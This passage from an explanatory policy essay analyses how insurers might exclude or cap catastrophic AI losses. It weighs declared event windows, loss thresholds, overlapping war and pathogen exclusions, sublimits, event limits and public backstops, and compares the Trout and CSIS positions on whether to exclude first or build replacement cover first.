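But catastrophe claims don't arrive evenly. An insurer that receives 10,000 software claims a year could have the same average if one event in a century produced 100 claims. A declaration with dates lets the insurer apply the exclusion only during the event, so far fewer ordinary claims are at risk of being wrongly excluded.

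| When the insurer can use the exclusion | Ordinary claims exposed over the century | Wrongly excluded at 1% | Rightly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | 100 |
| In the year of the event | About 10,000 | About 100 | 100 |
| In the declared week | About 190 | About 2 | 100 |

This is the strongest argument for part 5. The panel only has to keep the exclusion from applying in the other 5,199 weeks, so it doesn't need to understand AI any better than a claims handler does.

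The last row is probably too optimistic, because ordinary claims from the week of a disaster are harder to tell apart from claims the disaster caused. A shop whose card reader broke that Tuesday would have trouble showing that the failure was unrelated. If handlers wrongly excluded 20% of that week's ordinary claims, about 38 policyholders would lose cover, which is still far fewer than 10,000.

### Waiting to learn whether you are insured

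The drawback of that accuracy is that a policyholder with a valid claim may not know for six months whether it is insured. For example, a dental practice might lose $30,000 when its scheduling agent fails in the first hours of a wide outage. Whether it can collect depends on other companies' losses and on whether a committee finishes its work by day 180.

The drafter has to decide who holds the money in the meantime. If the insurer can wait, the practice may run out of cash first, which was the problem with the original LMA 5567. If the insurer must pay at once and can't recover the money, the practice keeps its $30,000, but a neighbor with the same loss gets nothing because it filed its claim a month later. Letting the insurer recover the money would treat them alike, but the practice could hardly spend a payment it might have to return. None of these options is attractive, but paying for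 the emergency response before anyone classifies the event, as Chubb does, would at least get the computers working.

A fixed threshold also means that a small difference in total losses can decide whether an insurer pays anything. An insurer that covers 2% of the losses owes $980 million if the total is $49 billion and nothing if it is $51 billion. The insurer would have a strong incentive to argue for a higher estimate, and its customers' lawyers for a lower one. Loss estimates are too imprecise to settle such a dispute. When the Cyber Monitoring Centre graded the 2025 attacks on British retailers, the top of its range was more than 60% above the bottom. A similar range here might run from $40 billion to $65 billion.

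Insurers would also save less than they might hope, because until the panel rules, an insurer can't be sure that it owes nothing and has to keep enough capital for the claims it expects the clause to remove. Lenders would be in doubt as well. Trout notes that bank loans often require terrorism insurance, which is partly why construction projects stopped when that cover disappeared after September 11. If a borrower's policy contained the specimen clause, the bank would lose cover for its collateral in the year it most needed it.

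### Attacks that another clause already excludes

Existing exclusions that don't mention AI would already apply to many of the events people fear most. In the pathogen case, a property insurer using the virus exclusion or LMA 5393 needs a laboratory result, not a finding about what the model contributed. A marine insurer can rely on CL370, which names biological weapons. The specimen clause is therefore least useful in the one test case where every insurer would want an exclusion, because it adds a disputed ground for refusing a claim that the insurer can already refuse.

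The war clauses also overlap with the AI exclusion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for the Binance theft within four days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*), though North Korea denies it. Under LMA 5564A, which excludes state cyber operations of any size, an insurer could cite the FBI's statement to deny the claim and ignore the AI tool. Under LMA 5567A, the loss would probably stay covered, because a theft from one exchange does not stop a country from functioning. LMA 5401, which excludes "unauthorised" acts, would probably also exclude break-ins at other companies by AI agents.

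Overlapping exclusions do an insurer no harm as long as nobody sells separate cover for AI catastrophes. Once somebody does, the overlap can leave a policyholder without cover from either policy. Suppose a business buys an AI catastrophe policy to replace the cover that the specimen clause removes, and that policy has its own war exclusion. If a hostile state then uses a model to shut down hospitals, the ordinary insurer can correctly refuse the claim as an AI catastrophe, and the specialist can correctly refuse it as war. The two policies would need an agreed order of priority, as the American nuclear exclusion and the nuclear pool's policy have.

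The clause mainly adds an exclusion for losses from a fault in a shared model that no attacker caused. None of the war, disease or infrastructure clauses described so far would exclude those losses.

### Limits that need no definition of AI

An insurer can protect itself against the same loss without defining AI. A sublimit caps what one policy pays for one kind of loss, such as a failure that hits many companies at once. An event limit caps what the insurer pays on all its policies together, and policyholders share that sum in proportion to their losses. Under a public backstop, the government pays most of the cost above a certain amount.

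The table uses invented numbers. One failure costs each of an insurer's 10,000 customers $1 million, for a total of $10 billion.

| Arrangement | Each firm receives | Insurer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special term | $1 million, if the insurer survives | $10 billion | Nobody |
| Catastrophe exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | The firms |
| Sublimit of $100,000 a policy | $100,000 | $1 billion | The firms |
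| Event limit of $500 million | $50,000 | $500 million | The firms |
| Government pays 80% above the first $1 billion | $1 million | $2.8 billion | The government ($7.2 billion) |

The sublimit causes the fewest problems. The policyholder can read the figure before buying, and a mistaken classification can reduce the payment but not eliminate it. If a claims handler wrongly treats 100 ordinary claims of $80,000 as part of a widespread failure, a $100,000 sublimit costs those customers nothing, whereas an exclusion would cost them $8 million. The insurer still has to know which losses belong to the same failure, unless it applies the sublimit to every software loss. But it does not have to establish whether the software contained AI, what the AI did or how much that mattered.

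Event limits protect the insurer better, but customers can't know their share until the insurer has counted every claim. American terrorism law already works this way for the largest losses, with payments shrinking in proportion once losses pass $100 billion in a year.

Ordinary policy limits also cap an insurer's loss when thousands of families sue one developer, which counting customers could not do. The insurer never pays more than the agreed limit, apart from legal costs in some policies. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, according to CSIS. The limit is enough protection for the insurer, but it doesn't help the families, who would have to collect the rest from a company that might not have the money.

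### What a public backstop would need

In the table, only the backstop pays the firms in full and leaves the insurer with a loss it can bear. The terrorism program is the closest American model, because private insurers pay first and the Treasury covers most of the loss above each insurer's deductible. The Treasury must then recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial premiums, unless the total loss is extremely large (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

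Carpenter and colleagues are mainly interested in a yearly exercise that the program runs. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused modeled losses of more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, arguing that insurers already estimate the kind of damage a bioweapon or a massive cyberattack would do, though in scenarios without AI.

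That argument also counts against defining the backstop by AI. If a week without a cloud provider costs the same whether terrorists, a bad update or a model's mistake caused it, Congress could set the trigger by insured losses alone. But it would then be promising to cover catastrophes of every kind, and legislators may not agree to that without knowing what they are paying for. Naming AI as the peril would limit the public's commitment, but it would also bring back every argument from the table of six losses.

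A backstop can also make insurers careless. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which operators pay for a large second layer of coverage themselves and the government has so far taken in slightly more than it has paid out.

### Exclude first, or build the replacement first

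Trout and colleagues nevertheless think insurers should, "at a minimum", begin excluding the AI catastrophes they now cover silently. They estimate that September 11 cost the economy about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and destroyed property account for $56 billion. Fear caused most of the rest, and insurers' sudden retreat added to the damage. They argue that an exclusion written before an AI catastrophe would warn businesses and governments while they still had time to make other arrangements.

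They regard the exclusion as a first step, because insurers that stopped there would be "largely abdicating their role in the economy". The next step would be to insure the excluded risk separately, in layers. The developers of the most capable models would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear plant operators have done. Investors could take another layer through catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster happens, though such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover because they are expensive. Government would take the top layer.

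Some evidence suggests that separating a risk helps insurers price it. Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure proved to be about the right order of magnitude. One historical success is weak evidence for a technology that changes every few months, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. But even without the nuclear figures, insurers have a reason to study a catastrophe only if they know they are covering it.

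CSIS objects that insurers are already "regulating by withdrawal". More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS argues that many businesses can't undertake an activity they can't insure. It gives the example of Iran's oil exports, which fell sharply after 2012 when Western sanctions cut off the liability insurance that tankers need to dock. CSIS wants the state insurance commissioners' association to convene a working group with the federal government before a second generation of exclusions becomes entrenched. It also wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for correlated AI losses.

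Most of this evidence concerns broad exclusions like Berkley's, which remove coverage for small everyday claims. It is weaker evidence against the specimen clause, which would have left all five real losses covered. CSIS also compares the failure of a shared model to terrorism or a pandemic and doubts that private insurers can absorb the losses. The two papers therefore agree that someone other than private insurers must bear the largest AI losses, and disagree mainly about what should come first.

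CSIS has the stronger argument on that question, and September 11 also supports it. Construction stopped because terrorism cover disappeared before anything replaced it, and an exclusion introduced in a year without major losses could have a similar effect on any project whose lender requires full cover. Trout concedes part of this, predicting that if someone only alerts insurers to catastrophic AI risk, they "will simply write new exclusions". The largest developers would then insure themselves, and smaller ones would go without cover. An insurer could avoid this gap by adding a sentence to the specimen clause saying that the exclusion takes effect only when a mutual, a pool or a government program is in place to cover the excluded losses.
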